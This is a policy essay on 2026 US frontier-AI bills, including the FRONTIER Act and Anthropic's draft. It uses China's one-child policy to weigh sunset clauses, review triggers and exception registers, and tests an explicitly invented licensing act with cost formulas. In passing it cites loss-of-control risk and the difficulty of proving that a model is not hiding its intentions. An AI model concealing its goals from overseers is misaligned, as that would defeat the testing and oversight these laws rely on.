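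### Permanent duties

The time limits in section 8 apply only to emergency orders. The safety frameworks, audits, registration, assessments and override of state law would continue until Congress repealed them.

The bill requires regular reviews and reports. The Under Secretary must review the rules for safety frameworks every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on whether there are enough outside assessors and whether they are independent of the AI industry. The Secretary must report to Congress on emergency orders twice a year. None of these requires Congress to vote or covers whether developers still need to meet the standing duties.

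This is easier to defend for some duties than for others. A report on a new model costs little compared with training it, and a lapse would cut off information that officials need to judge everything else. The override is harder to defend because it takes a power away from the states on the assumption that the federal rules will be good enough. If those rules proved weak, the states couldn't step in until Congress repealed the override. Under the June draft, the states could have stepped in after three years unless Congress had renewed the override.

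### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own bill among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Lau and colleagues, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to show a federal court that the model was about to cause foreseeable harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer's loss of control over it. The harm would have to amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's SB 53.

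The numbers in Anthropic's draft are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the order of events differs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision later, so a mistaken order can hold up the developer for 45 days or more. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while the government argues its case, so if the model is dangerous, a delay in court leaves the public exposed. A judge would probably be better than a Secretary at ending an unjustified order, but worse at issuing a justified one in time.

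AI safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and out of line with Anthropic's reputation for caution. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block or suspend than they are under current law. That seems right if the court route replaced the powers the Commerce Department used in June to remove two models without asking a judge. Both models were Anthropic's, so the company had an obvious interest in the change, though any developer might reasonably want a judge involved after that. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would update the wording on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

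### Where the bills stand

By September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, and Anthropic had promised to revise its own draft.

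Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The new Congress will be very different, with Democrats holding at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

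Even so, the Democrats can't pass an AI law alone, because they are four votes short of the 60 that the Senate usually needs to end debate. Trump, who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators in a full Congress, so the Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Any law will probably need support from both parties. That may favour a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the House.

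The new Congress also has to decide who will oversee AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. Without a select committee, several committees could each claim authority over a future AI law, and none would have a clear duty to ask whether the law was still needed.

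## Whether the Chinese case is a fair precedent for AI controls

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would have end dates, but a developer's standing duties would not. China's birth limits suggest a five-step argument for giving those duties end dates too.

1. A control that a government adopts in an emergency, on the strength of forecasts, tends to outlast its reason.
2. Exceptions relieve the pressure for repeal and so delay it.
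3. A binding end date or review trigger would have ended the one-child limit sooner.
4. AI licences and compute limits share the features that made the one-child limit last.
5. AI licences and compute limits should therefore carry end dates, review triggers and exception registers.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) links the one-child policy to fear of AI, but does not argue for time limits. The essay likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. It counts the policy among the results of Ehrlich's alarm. This history is loose, because the projections that helped justify the limit came from Song Jian, who adapted the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily", according to *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005). A failed forecast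 of famine is also poor evidence about AI. But the essay repeats a good question from the writer Stewart Brand about how many years must pass without the catastrophe before a forecaster admits the reasoning was wrong, and China's planners never set a date for doing so.

### Whether emergency controls outlast their reasons

The one-child limit stayed in place for more than twenty years after the reason for it had gone, but one case can't establish a tendency, and people are more likely to remember controls that lasted than controls that were lifted. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) sorts past moratoriums on technology into two groups. Some ended within a few years, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the American halt in 2014 to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting bans, such as the 1958 moratorium on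 nuclear tests and various moratoriums on human cloning.

The cases of hardening are less clear than they look. The test moratorium broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the partial ban of 1963 was a separate agreement. Barnett also cites Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and went on to phase out nuclear power. But the German parliament voted for the phase-out that June, by a large majority. The three-month limit had forced a decision, but an end date can't prevent a permanent ban when most legislators want one.

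### AI controls that ended early

American controls on AI have mostly been short-lived. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did not last that long. Issued days before the administration left office, it would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 the department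 also withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

None of these controls ended because the danger had passed. The executive order ended because a new president took office, and models became far more capable afterwards. That is the opposite of China's failure, and a sunset clause would not have prevented it. All three controls were acts of the executive branch, so a new president or an official could undo them without a vote. None had lasted long enough to create an agency whose staff and income depended on the control.

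In May 2026, however, Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department had announced a repeal but had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes an industry official who said some companies had heard that they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the government has five years to act on a violation, so relying on a press release carries some risk. Chinese couples whom a village leader had let off informally were in much the same position.

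Repeal also didn't keep the government out of AI for long. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, both minor compared with what the Trump administration has built since June 2026. It also cites an Axios report that officials gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

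So the tendency in the first premise is unproven. China's limit lasted because a large agency depended on it and nobody had to decide whether to keep it. An AI licence written into statute, with a permanent regulator, could come to meet both conditions. The controls that have ended so far met neither, so they are weak evidence about how long such a licence would last.

### Exceptions and the pressure for repeal

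China's exceptions to the one-child limit reduced the pressure to change it for everyone, but without them the leaders might have repeated the 1983 sterilisation campaign instead of giving up the limit.

China relaxed its limit for the villages that forged sterilisation certificates and kept it for city couples, who were more compliant. AI laws tend to do the opposite, with thresholds for compute, revenue and spending that exempt small developers and leave the largest companies under the rule. Those companies have the most lawyers and lobbyists, so the exemptions leave most of the pressure for repeal in place.

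An exception for the government is more worrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists a national-security exemption among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong. He warns that it could push AI work from the civilian to the military sector, with less openness and less democratic oversight. An exemption would also give the officials who decide whether to lift the control less reason to do so, because they would already have the models they wanted.

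Exceptions can prolong a good control as well as a bad one. The methyl bromide exemptions gave growers time to change, and the ban survived and worked. The second premise is therefore a reason to count exceptions and give them end dates, but it doesn't show that governments should refuse them.

### What an end date is worth when rulers renew their own rules

In China, the rulers would have decided whether to renew the limit. If the Open Letter had contained a binding expiry date of 25 September 2010, they could have extended it in a single sentence. They very probably would have done so, since they had declared in 2007 that the policy would stay unchanged for the foreseeable future.

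The Chinese government planned population policy in five-year cycles, so it also had a regular chance to reconsider the one-child limit. The birth-planning commission ran the 2004 review itself and the limit survived, so a formal review date would have achieved little unless someone outside the commission had supplied the evidence.

A sunset clause might still have helped by making it less safe for leaders to keep the policy. A leader as cautious as Wen Jiabao, who thought one term was too short for such a change, leaves existing policy in place. With an expiry date, someone would have had to approve an extension, whether for thirty years or five. Reformers would also have had a stronger argument. They spent years citing the Letter's sentence about thirty years, even though it was not binding.

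How often the leaders had to decide would probably have mattered more than whether the date was binding. Suppose that, once fertility had fallen below replacement level, each scheduled decision had a one-in-five chance of ending the limit. A single decision in 2010 could have ended it at most five years early, for an expected gain of one year. Decisions every five years from 1980 would have given the leaders four such chances to end it.

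| Decision | Chance that the limit ends then | Years saved | Chance × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 16% | 15 | 2.4 |
| 2005 | 12.8% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.2% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 59% | | 8.2 |

The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, and the total is too optimistic because it assumes the decisions were independent, when the same commission would have given the same advice each time. American presidents have had to decide every year since 2001 whether to continue the export-control emergency, and they kept renewing it even after Congress passed a new statute for the controls in 2018.

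Another difficulty is that local officials had never needed a law to impose the limit, so they might have kept enforcing it after the written policy expired.

An end date on the one-child limit alone would still have let China replace it with a higher limit, as it did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that China still forbids a fourth child and enforces that limit brutally on Uyghurs and ethnic Kazakhs. To end the control itself, the date would have had to apply to the state's power to limit births at all.

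The third premise is therefore plausible for frequent decisions based on independent evidence, but weak for a single date thirty years away. End dates should be more effective in a country where the body that regulates doesn't also decide whether to renew the rules, as Congress's refusal to extend Section 702 showed. But some American controls on AI resemble the Chinese arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who issues an emergency order would also renew it. The Center for American Progress wants any temporary power to restrict a model to include mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, which would involve people who didn't issue the order.

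### How an AI licence differs from a birth limit

China's birth limit applied to hundreds of millions of households, whereas a frontier licence would apply to a few rich companies. A company that can't release a model knows what it has lost and can hire people to fight the restriction. Most Chinese couples had no such means, and the pilots that might have shown them an alternative were kept out of the press. An AI control is therefore less likely to last through inertia alone. But established companies may come to support a licence that keeps newcomers out, whereas couples had no comparable reason to support the birth limit.

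Courts and elections also matter to the comparison. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency's licensing criteria must not be "arbitrary" or "capricious", and that it must normally publish a new rule for comment before issuing it. A company can sue if the agency breaks either requirement. But there are exceptions to the ordinary procedure for military and foreign affairs and for emergencies, and AI rules may often fall under them. Procedure also slows repeal, as with the Diffusion Rule, which the government has abandoned but not formally repealed. Elections can end a control much faster, though for reasons that may be unrelated to whether it is still needed.

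Competition between states limits AI controls. China's one-child policy faced no such limit, because births in other countries could not have made it pointless. Bostrom observes that a pause by one leading developer ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

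Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this rivalry to work out how quickly a country should be able to leave a treaty that caps training compute. A country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal. That is short for a treaty, and a member that only wanted to race ahead could also use it.

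The danger may also grow while the control is in force. China's population problem was easing by the 1990s, but AI gets cheaper to build every year. Barnett cites estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years and that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. At those rates, achieving a given result would become about 400 times cheaper over five years, about 4 times from cheaper computation and about 100 times from needing less of it. This assumes that research on training methods continues during the pause, which Barnett expects because small groups can do it almost anywhere. A control with a fixed end date could therefore expire when the reason for it is stronger than at the start.

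The same arithmetic makes a long pause harder to lift, because developers could use all the stored-up progress at once. Barnett expects governments to foresee this and hesitate to lift the pause. China's planners also feared a rebound in births, but it never came. A rebound in AI is more likely, because companies want to train larger models far more than Chinese couples wanted second children. To address this, Finke proposes raising the compute cap in steps instead of removing it.

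Whether or not the Chinese case is a fair precedent, uncertainty about AI is a reason to keep the terms of controls short. The economist Sumner suggests in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that rapid progress could make almost any social trend, including birth rates, impossible to forecast. If that is right, legislators cannot know today what a licence should require in thirty years.

Finally, the two cases differ morally. Wang and colleagues describe the one-child policy as possibly among the most "draconian" examples of social engineering. A forced abortion injures a woman in a way that no later reform can undo. A company refused a training run loses money and time, but may be able to go ahead later. Horror at China's policy is therefore no reason to put an end date on an AI licence, and it would be unfair to liken officials who want licensing to those who ordered the 1983 campaign.

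Most of these differences make an AI control less likely to last by accident than the birth limit was. But an AI control could still share some of the birth limit's drafting faults. If a law requires developers to wait until AI is "safe" without saying who judges or by what test, it has the same fault as the Open Letter's promise about population pressure. A regulator that runs the only tests could dismiss evidence against its own control, as the commission did. The fourth premise holds for laws with these gaps, so there is reason to close them whether or not the law also has an end date.

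### The fear of an indefinite pause

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal limits delaying advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. Barnett said governments could do this by banning development outright, extending a pause that was meant to be short, or regulating so strictly that the effect is the same as a ban. The example given for strict regulation was the American nuclear industry, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

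The strongest reason to expect an extension is the standard of proof. If developers must prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions, Barnett doubts they could do it in six months, or perhaps even in decades. A pause could therefore become permanent without any official deciding that it should. By late 2026 nothing close to such a pause had happened, and several milder controls had been reversed, so the upper end of Barnett's range now looks too high. But the estimate had no deadline, and public concern about AI has grown since 2023.

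Barnett's other worry is enforcement. As training gets cheaper, a lasting worldwide pause would have to control ever more people, and Barnett thinks it might require a global police state. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023) replies that regulation can stifle one field while the rest of society goes on as before. This is convincing for technologies that need large, visible facilities, as frontier training still does, but less convincing for a pause that lasts until anyone with a modest budget can train a dangerous model.

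Bostrom also fears that a brief moratorium could unintentionally become a "de facto permaban" in two ways. People avoid an immediate risk more strongly than a distant one, so on each planned launch date they may decide to wait a little longer. The decision-makers may also always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and so can wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. China's leadership was a dominant actor of this kind, and it too kept finding reasons to wait.

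Bostrom argues that a long delay would cause deaths. In the simplest version of his argument, he compares launching superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if all goes well, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, he finds that the best delay is usually months or a few years, ideally after the technology exists and before full release.

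The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The calculation also counts only people alive today, leaving out everyone whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born. In the comments on the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend this viewpoint as the correct one. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). Still, the paper is a fair warning that refusing a training run could have victims, even if nobody could identify them.

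People who fear an endless pause have most reason to worry about treaties. A legislature can repeal a permanent statute, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it, the treaty's nature implies it, or all of them consent. None of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed includes a condition for ending it once its purpose has been met. Finke proposes that a compute cap last five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This gives the pause a real end, but the cap could end because the drafters disagreed, even if the danger hadn't changed.

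### Permanent licences for other hazards

Many people who want AI licences don't regard them as emergency measures. Since 1938 American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 that it works. Few people want these requirements to expire, because the next untested drug will be as dangerous as the last. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a similar system in which only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The aim is a stable state, with no natural end date, in which governments know about every frontier training run and have assessed its risks.

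Comparing AI with medicines supports permanent licensing, while comparing it with China's birth limits supports an expiry date. The choice depends on whether the danger from AI is temporary, like a boom generation reaching marriage age, or a lasting property of the technology. Even if developers found a reliable way to make powerful systems safe, the danger might persist, because someone could build one without using it. On the evidence so far, the comparison with medicines better fits systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the comparison with a temporary emergency fits a general halt to development.

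Supporters of permanent licensing can still accept expiry dates within it. An American nuclear reactor's first licence lasts at most 40 years, after which the operator must apply for renewal, but the requirement to hold a licence doesn't lapse. Congress also has to renew the fees that fund much of the work of approving medicines every five years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years and became permanent because its members met in 1995 and decided to extend it indefinitely, which is very different from what happened in China in 2010.

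Aviation adds a trigger for reviewing individual approvals. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the DO-330 standard, which covers software tools used in developing aircraft systems. The standard defines which changes to a tool need a new assessment and requires the applicant to prove that a change is harmless. The paper contrasts this with AI governance documents, whose default is "implicit permanent validity". An AI licence could similarly end after a major change to the model or to the tools it can use.

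Nuclear regulation is a warning as well as a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) says that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, and built no plants until 2023. Both claims are exaggerated. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors already planned or under construction came into service after 1975. But new projects did become very rare, because of regulation as well as high costs and weak demand. People blame regulators for accidents but seldom for plants that are never built, so a permanent licensing requirement needs some regular check on what it prevents.

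A person can fear an endless pause and still accept lasting rules, as Barnett does. One reply to the essay called for continued oversight "forever" of any system that isn't rigorously shown to be safe. Barnett answered that locking in good regulations would be fine if people knew how to write them. Barnett objected only to stopping the technology until further notice.

### The case against licensing

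Some critics think any licence is a mistake, even one with an end date. Pessimists Archive argues that slowing AI will kill people whom new drugs could have saved. Industry groups also object to lighter measures. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the trade group NetChoice warned that the audits in the June draft bill could expose companies' trade secrets.

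The risk of political abuse is a stronger objection. The Center for American Progress, which supports some federal power to restrict dangerous models, imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. A president could also block one company's release while approving a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble ruling them out because the government's testing framework is secret. Publishing the criteria and letting courts review refusals would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an official could still find a technical reason for delay.

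Barnett suggests compulsory liability insurance as one alternative, though he is also open to licences for releasing powerful systems. Insurers would charge more for riskier models, and no official would have to approve a release. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but it would work badly for a disaster that killed millions, since no insurer could pay the claims and a developer might not survive to be sued.

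Opponents of licensing also have reason to distrust the fifth premise, because a promise of expiry can win votes for a law that would otherwise fail. A licensing law that expires after five years could still do most of its damage in the first two, when a new company is short of money and waiting for permission to train its first large model.

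## A compute licence with all three devices, tested on five futures

Combining a sunset clause, a review trigger and an exception register might ease the worries of both opponents and supporters of licensing. To test this, suppose the United States adopts a Training Licence Act that takes effect on 1 January 2028. The act and the probabilities and sums of money in the examples are invented.

The closest real bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar companies from releasing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no trigger for an earlier vote and no list of exceptions, and it doesn't require companies to get permission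 before training a system.

The invented act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical limits and would ban training runs above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three of those four would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at 10²² in one and 10²⁵ in the other two. By those standards, 10²⁶ is a high threshold for a licence.

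### The invented act

- **Licence.** A company needs a licence from a Licensing Office in the Commerce Department before it starts a training run above the line. The Office must decide within 60 days and give written reasons, and the company can challenge a refusal in court.
- **Sunset clause.** The licence requirement ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress passes a law to renew it.
- **Review trigger.** A testing panel, whose members the Government Accountability Office (GAO) appoints, runs the same tests every January and July. If the panel reports that one of three conditions holds, each house of Congress must vote within 60 days on ending, keeping or changing the licence. The Senate's debate has a time limit, so a simple majority is enough. If no new law results, the licence stays in force until its sunset date.
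- **Exception register.** The Office can excuse a run for up to 12 months. It publishes an entry for each exception, along with the total number of runs above the line. GAO checks any entry that the Office keeps secret.

The three conditions cover different ways the act could go wrong. The first applies if models above the line have added nothing to the danger in two consecutive rounds of tests. The second applies if a model trained with a tenth of the compute matches the January 2028 scores of models at the line. The third applies if more than half of the past year's runs above the line went ahead under exceptions.

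A statute can't guarantee a vote, because each house controls its own procedures and could set the deadline aside. But it would have to do so openly, which China's leaders did not have to do in 2010.

The table shows what would happen in five futures if the act had none, one or all three of the devices. It assumes that nobody manages to repeal the licence unless something forces a vote.

| Future | No device | Sunset only | Trigger only | Register only | All three |
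|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger falls | Licence stays | Ends January 2031, unless renewed | Vote by September 2029, but no end date | Licence stays | Vote by September 2029, with expiry as a backstop |
| Danger persists, Congress deadlocked | Licence stays | Licence lapses | Licence stays | Licence stays | Licence lapses |
| Danger rises below the line | Licence misses it | Congress redesigns the licence or lets it lapse by January 2031 | Vote by September 2030 | Licence misses it | Vote by September 2030, expiry three months later |
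| Exceptions multiply | Nobody knows how many | Renewal vote without a count | No vote, because nobody has a count | Public count, but no vote | Vote by March 2030 |
| Government restores a lapsed licence under another power | No lapse | Control returns with no end date | No lapse unless Congress votes to end the licence | No lapse | Control returns with none of the devices |

### When the danger falls, or Congress is stuck

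The danger could fall even while models become more capable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, says lawmakers could raise or remove a threshold if adequate protective measures appeared or models at that level proved safe. For example, a model's advice on making a virus would be less useful if every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders. The panel would have to test models without the safeguards that the licence requires. Otherwise a good result might only mean that the licence was working, much as China's birth commission attributed low fertility to its birth limit.

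Suppose the panel finds no added danger in January and July 2029. Without any device, the licence would continue, and companies that already held one might be content to let newcomers wait. A sunset clause alone would end it about 17 months after the July test. A trigger alone would bring a vote by September 2029, but a cautious Congress might keep the licence, which would then have no end date. The full act does better because it gives Congress an early chance to end the licence and a second chance if it wrongly keeps it the first time.

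In a deadlock, by contrast, the act with all three devices would do worse than a permanent law. If the danger hasn't changed by 2030, and 55 senators want to renew the licence but can't get the 60 votes to end debate, the licence lapses. The trigger doesn't prevent this, because none of its conditions holds.

Such a deadlock may have little to do with the control itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they tell one another about cyber threats. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency had helped hold up its long-term renewal. If the Licensing Office were unpopular, the renewal of a useful licence could be delayed in the same way.

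### When the danger moves below the line

A developer can make a model more dangerous without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving it more computation when it answers, which is called inference. It finds that no existing regime attaches duties to inference. The Institute for Law & AI article estimates that improvements after training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. On that estimate, a model trained with between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match an unimproved model at the invented act's threshold.

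The trigger would catch this only if progress were fast enough, because a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes about 3.3 halvings.

| Halving time | A tenth is enough after | Vote by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | September 2029 |
| 8 months | 27 months | September 2030 |
| 14 months | 47 months | After the sunset date |

At the middle rate, the trigger would bring the vote forward by only about three months. The drafters could make the trigger more sensitive by using a third of the compute instead of a tenth, though small differences in test scores might then set it off by accident. The register wouldn't help, because a run below the line needs no exception.

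The trigger also depends on accurate reports of how much compute each developer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that governments rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A developer that wanted to avoid a vote could overstate the compute behind an efficient model, so the panel would need access to data-centre records as well as the models.

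### When exceptions multiply

Suppose companies start 40 runs above the line in 2029, and the Office excuses 22 of them, or 55 per cent. With a register alone, journalists and competitors could see that most runs were being excused, but no official would have to respond. With a trigger alone, the panel would have no reliable count. With both, the panel would report the figure in January 2030 and Congress would have to vote by the end of March.

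The count works only if the Office approves exceptions one at a time. According to Arnold and Bernardo, drafters of an exemption must decide what evidence it needs, who grants it, how long it lasts, how fixed the criteria are, and whether it applies automatically. A company that could exempt itself might never appear in the register. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend considering carve-outs, which completely exclude groups such as small businesses or some open-source developers from the statute. Carve-outs save a lot of paperwork, but the panel should keep counting any runs that Congress carves out later.

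### When the control returns under another power

Suppose the licence lapses in January 2031, and a week later the president imposes a similar requirement through export controls. The sunset clause would then have replaced a control written by Congress with one imposed by the president, as happened when American export controls continued after their statute expired. The trigger and the register would end with the act.

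A power over exports can also restrict use at home. According to the Cato Institute, the government's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic found the order so complex that it suspended both models for everybody.

The invented act therefore needs a fourth clause that stays in force after the sunset date. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a partial model because it would let a developer sue over any order that is based on imminent catastrophic risk but issued outside the act. The fourth clause could go further and cover any order that requires permission for a run above the line, whatever the stated reason. Such an order would end after 90 days unless Congress approved it.

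A complete ban on substitute powers would be simpler but dangerous in a deadlock, when an emergency order might be the only protection left. Allowing them for ninety days would give Congress some time without giving the president a permanent replacement. A later Congress could still repeal the clause, and a president might argue that it interfered with constitutional powers over national security.

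A control built into chips could also outlast its law. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would need a cryptographic licence, or digital key, to carry out a very large training run. An authority could issue temporary keys and withdraw permission by not renewing them. If the statute expired and the Office closed, the chips would still need keys, but nobody would be issuing them. A law that used such devices would have to require the Office to release permanent keys before the sunset date.

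### A formula for the trade-off

Two of these futures pull in opposite directions. If the danger falls, the sunset clause removes a licence that nobody needs, and if Congress is deadlocked, it removes one that people do need. A simple formula weighs these outcomes, using five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the control is still needed when it expires.
- *r* is the chance that Congress fails to renew a needed control.
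- *e* is the chance that an unneeded control ends only because of the date, leaving out cases where Congress would have repealed it anyway.
- *L* is the cost of a wrongful lapse, when a needed control ends.
- *P* is the cost of wrongful survival, when an unneeded control continues.

The expected cost of having the clause is *p* × *r* × *L*, and the expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × *e* × *P*. The sunset clause is worth having if

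*p* × *r* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *e* × *P*.

With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the left side is 0.06 × *L* and the right side is 0.2 × *P*. The clause is worth including unless *L* is more than about 3.3 times *P*. This threshold changes a good deal when the probabilities change.

| *p* | *r* | *e* | Clause pays if *L* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 × *P* |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 × *P* |
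| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.7 × *P* |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × *P* |

Nobody knows *r* for AI laws, and the record of renewals is too mixed to estimate it from. A legislature can still influence *r*, for example by guaranteeing a vote on renewal or by keeping the sunset date away from an election.

Suppose an unneeded licence would cost $10 billion in delayed products and compliance. With the first row's probabilities, the clause is worth including if a wrongful lapse would cost less than about $33 billion. If the licence guards against a $5 trillion disaster, a lapse that raised the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.7 percentage points would have an expected cost above that limit. Reasonable people could easily disagree over a difference that small.

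A large *L* isn't enough to decide the question, because *P* may be large too. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that delaying advanced AI leads to deaths would consider an unneeded licence that slowed development very harmful. *L* also depends on how quickly Congress could repair a mistake. A two-month lapse would do much less harm than a permanent one, unless somebody used those two months to train and release a model that nobody could recall.

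The calculation covers only one expiry date, but shorter terms expire more often. Over 20 years, the three-year term would need six renewals and the Senate bill's seven-year term would need two. If a needed control has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing at each renewal, its chance of lasting the 20 years would be 53 per cent (0.9⁶) under the three-year term and 81 per cent (0.9²) under the seven-year term. But the three-year term would end an unneeded licence sooner, so the better length again depends on *L* and *P*.

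### When a wrongful lapse would be very costly

If *L* is very large, it makes sense to look for a device with a smaller *r*, even if its *e* is also smaller. Two alternatives to an ordinary sunset clause would probably lower both.

With a compulsory vote, both houses must vote by the sunset date on whether to end the licence, but it continues unless they pass a law ending it. A deadlock therefore keeps the licence in place. An unneeded licence also becomes harder to end, because its opponents need a majority in each house and the president's signature.

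With renewal on fresh findings, the licence would end on the sunset date unless the testing panel published a new finding, based on current facts, that the licence was still needed. Each finding would extend the licence by a year. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work in a similar way. A panel would probably let few needed licences lapse. But experts who found a danger last year may be inclined to find it again, so their pay shouldn't depend on the licence continuing.

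Suppose *r* is 0.02 and *e* is 0.2 for a compulsory vote, and *r* is 0.005 and *e* is 0.1 for renewal on findings. With *p* still at 0.6, the table shows each device's expected benefit minus its expected cost, as a multiple of *P*. A permanent law with no device scores zero.

| *L* | Ordinary sunset | Compulsory vote | Renewal on findings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × *P* | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.03 | Ordinary sunset |
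| 4 × *P* | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | Compulsory vote, narrowly |
| 10 × *P* | −0.40 | −0.04 | +0.01 | Renewal on findings |
| 20 × *P* | −1.00 | −0.16 | −0.02 | No device |

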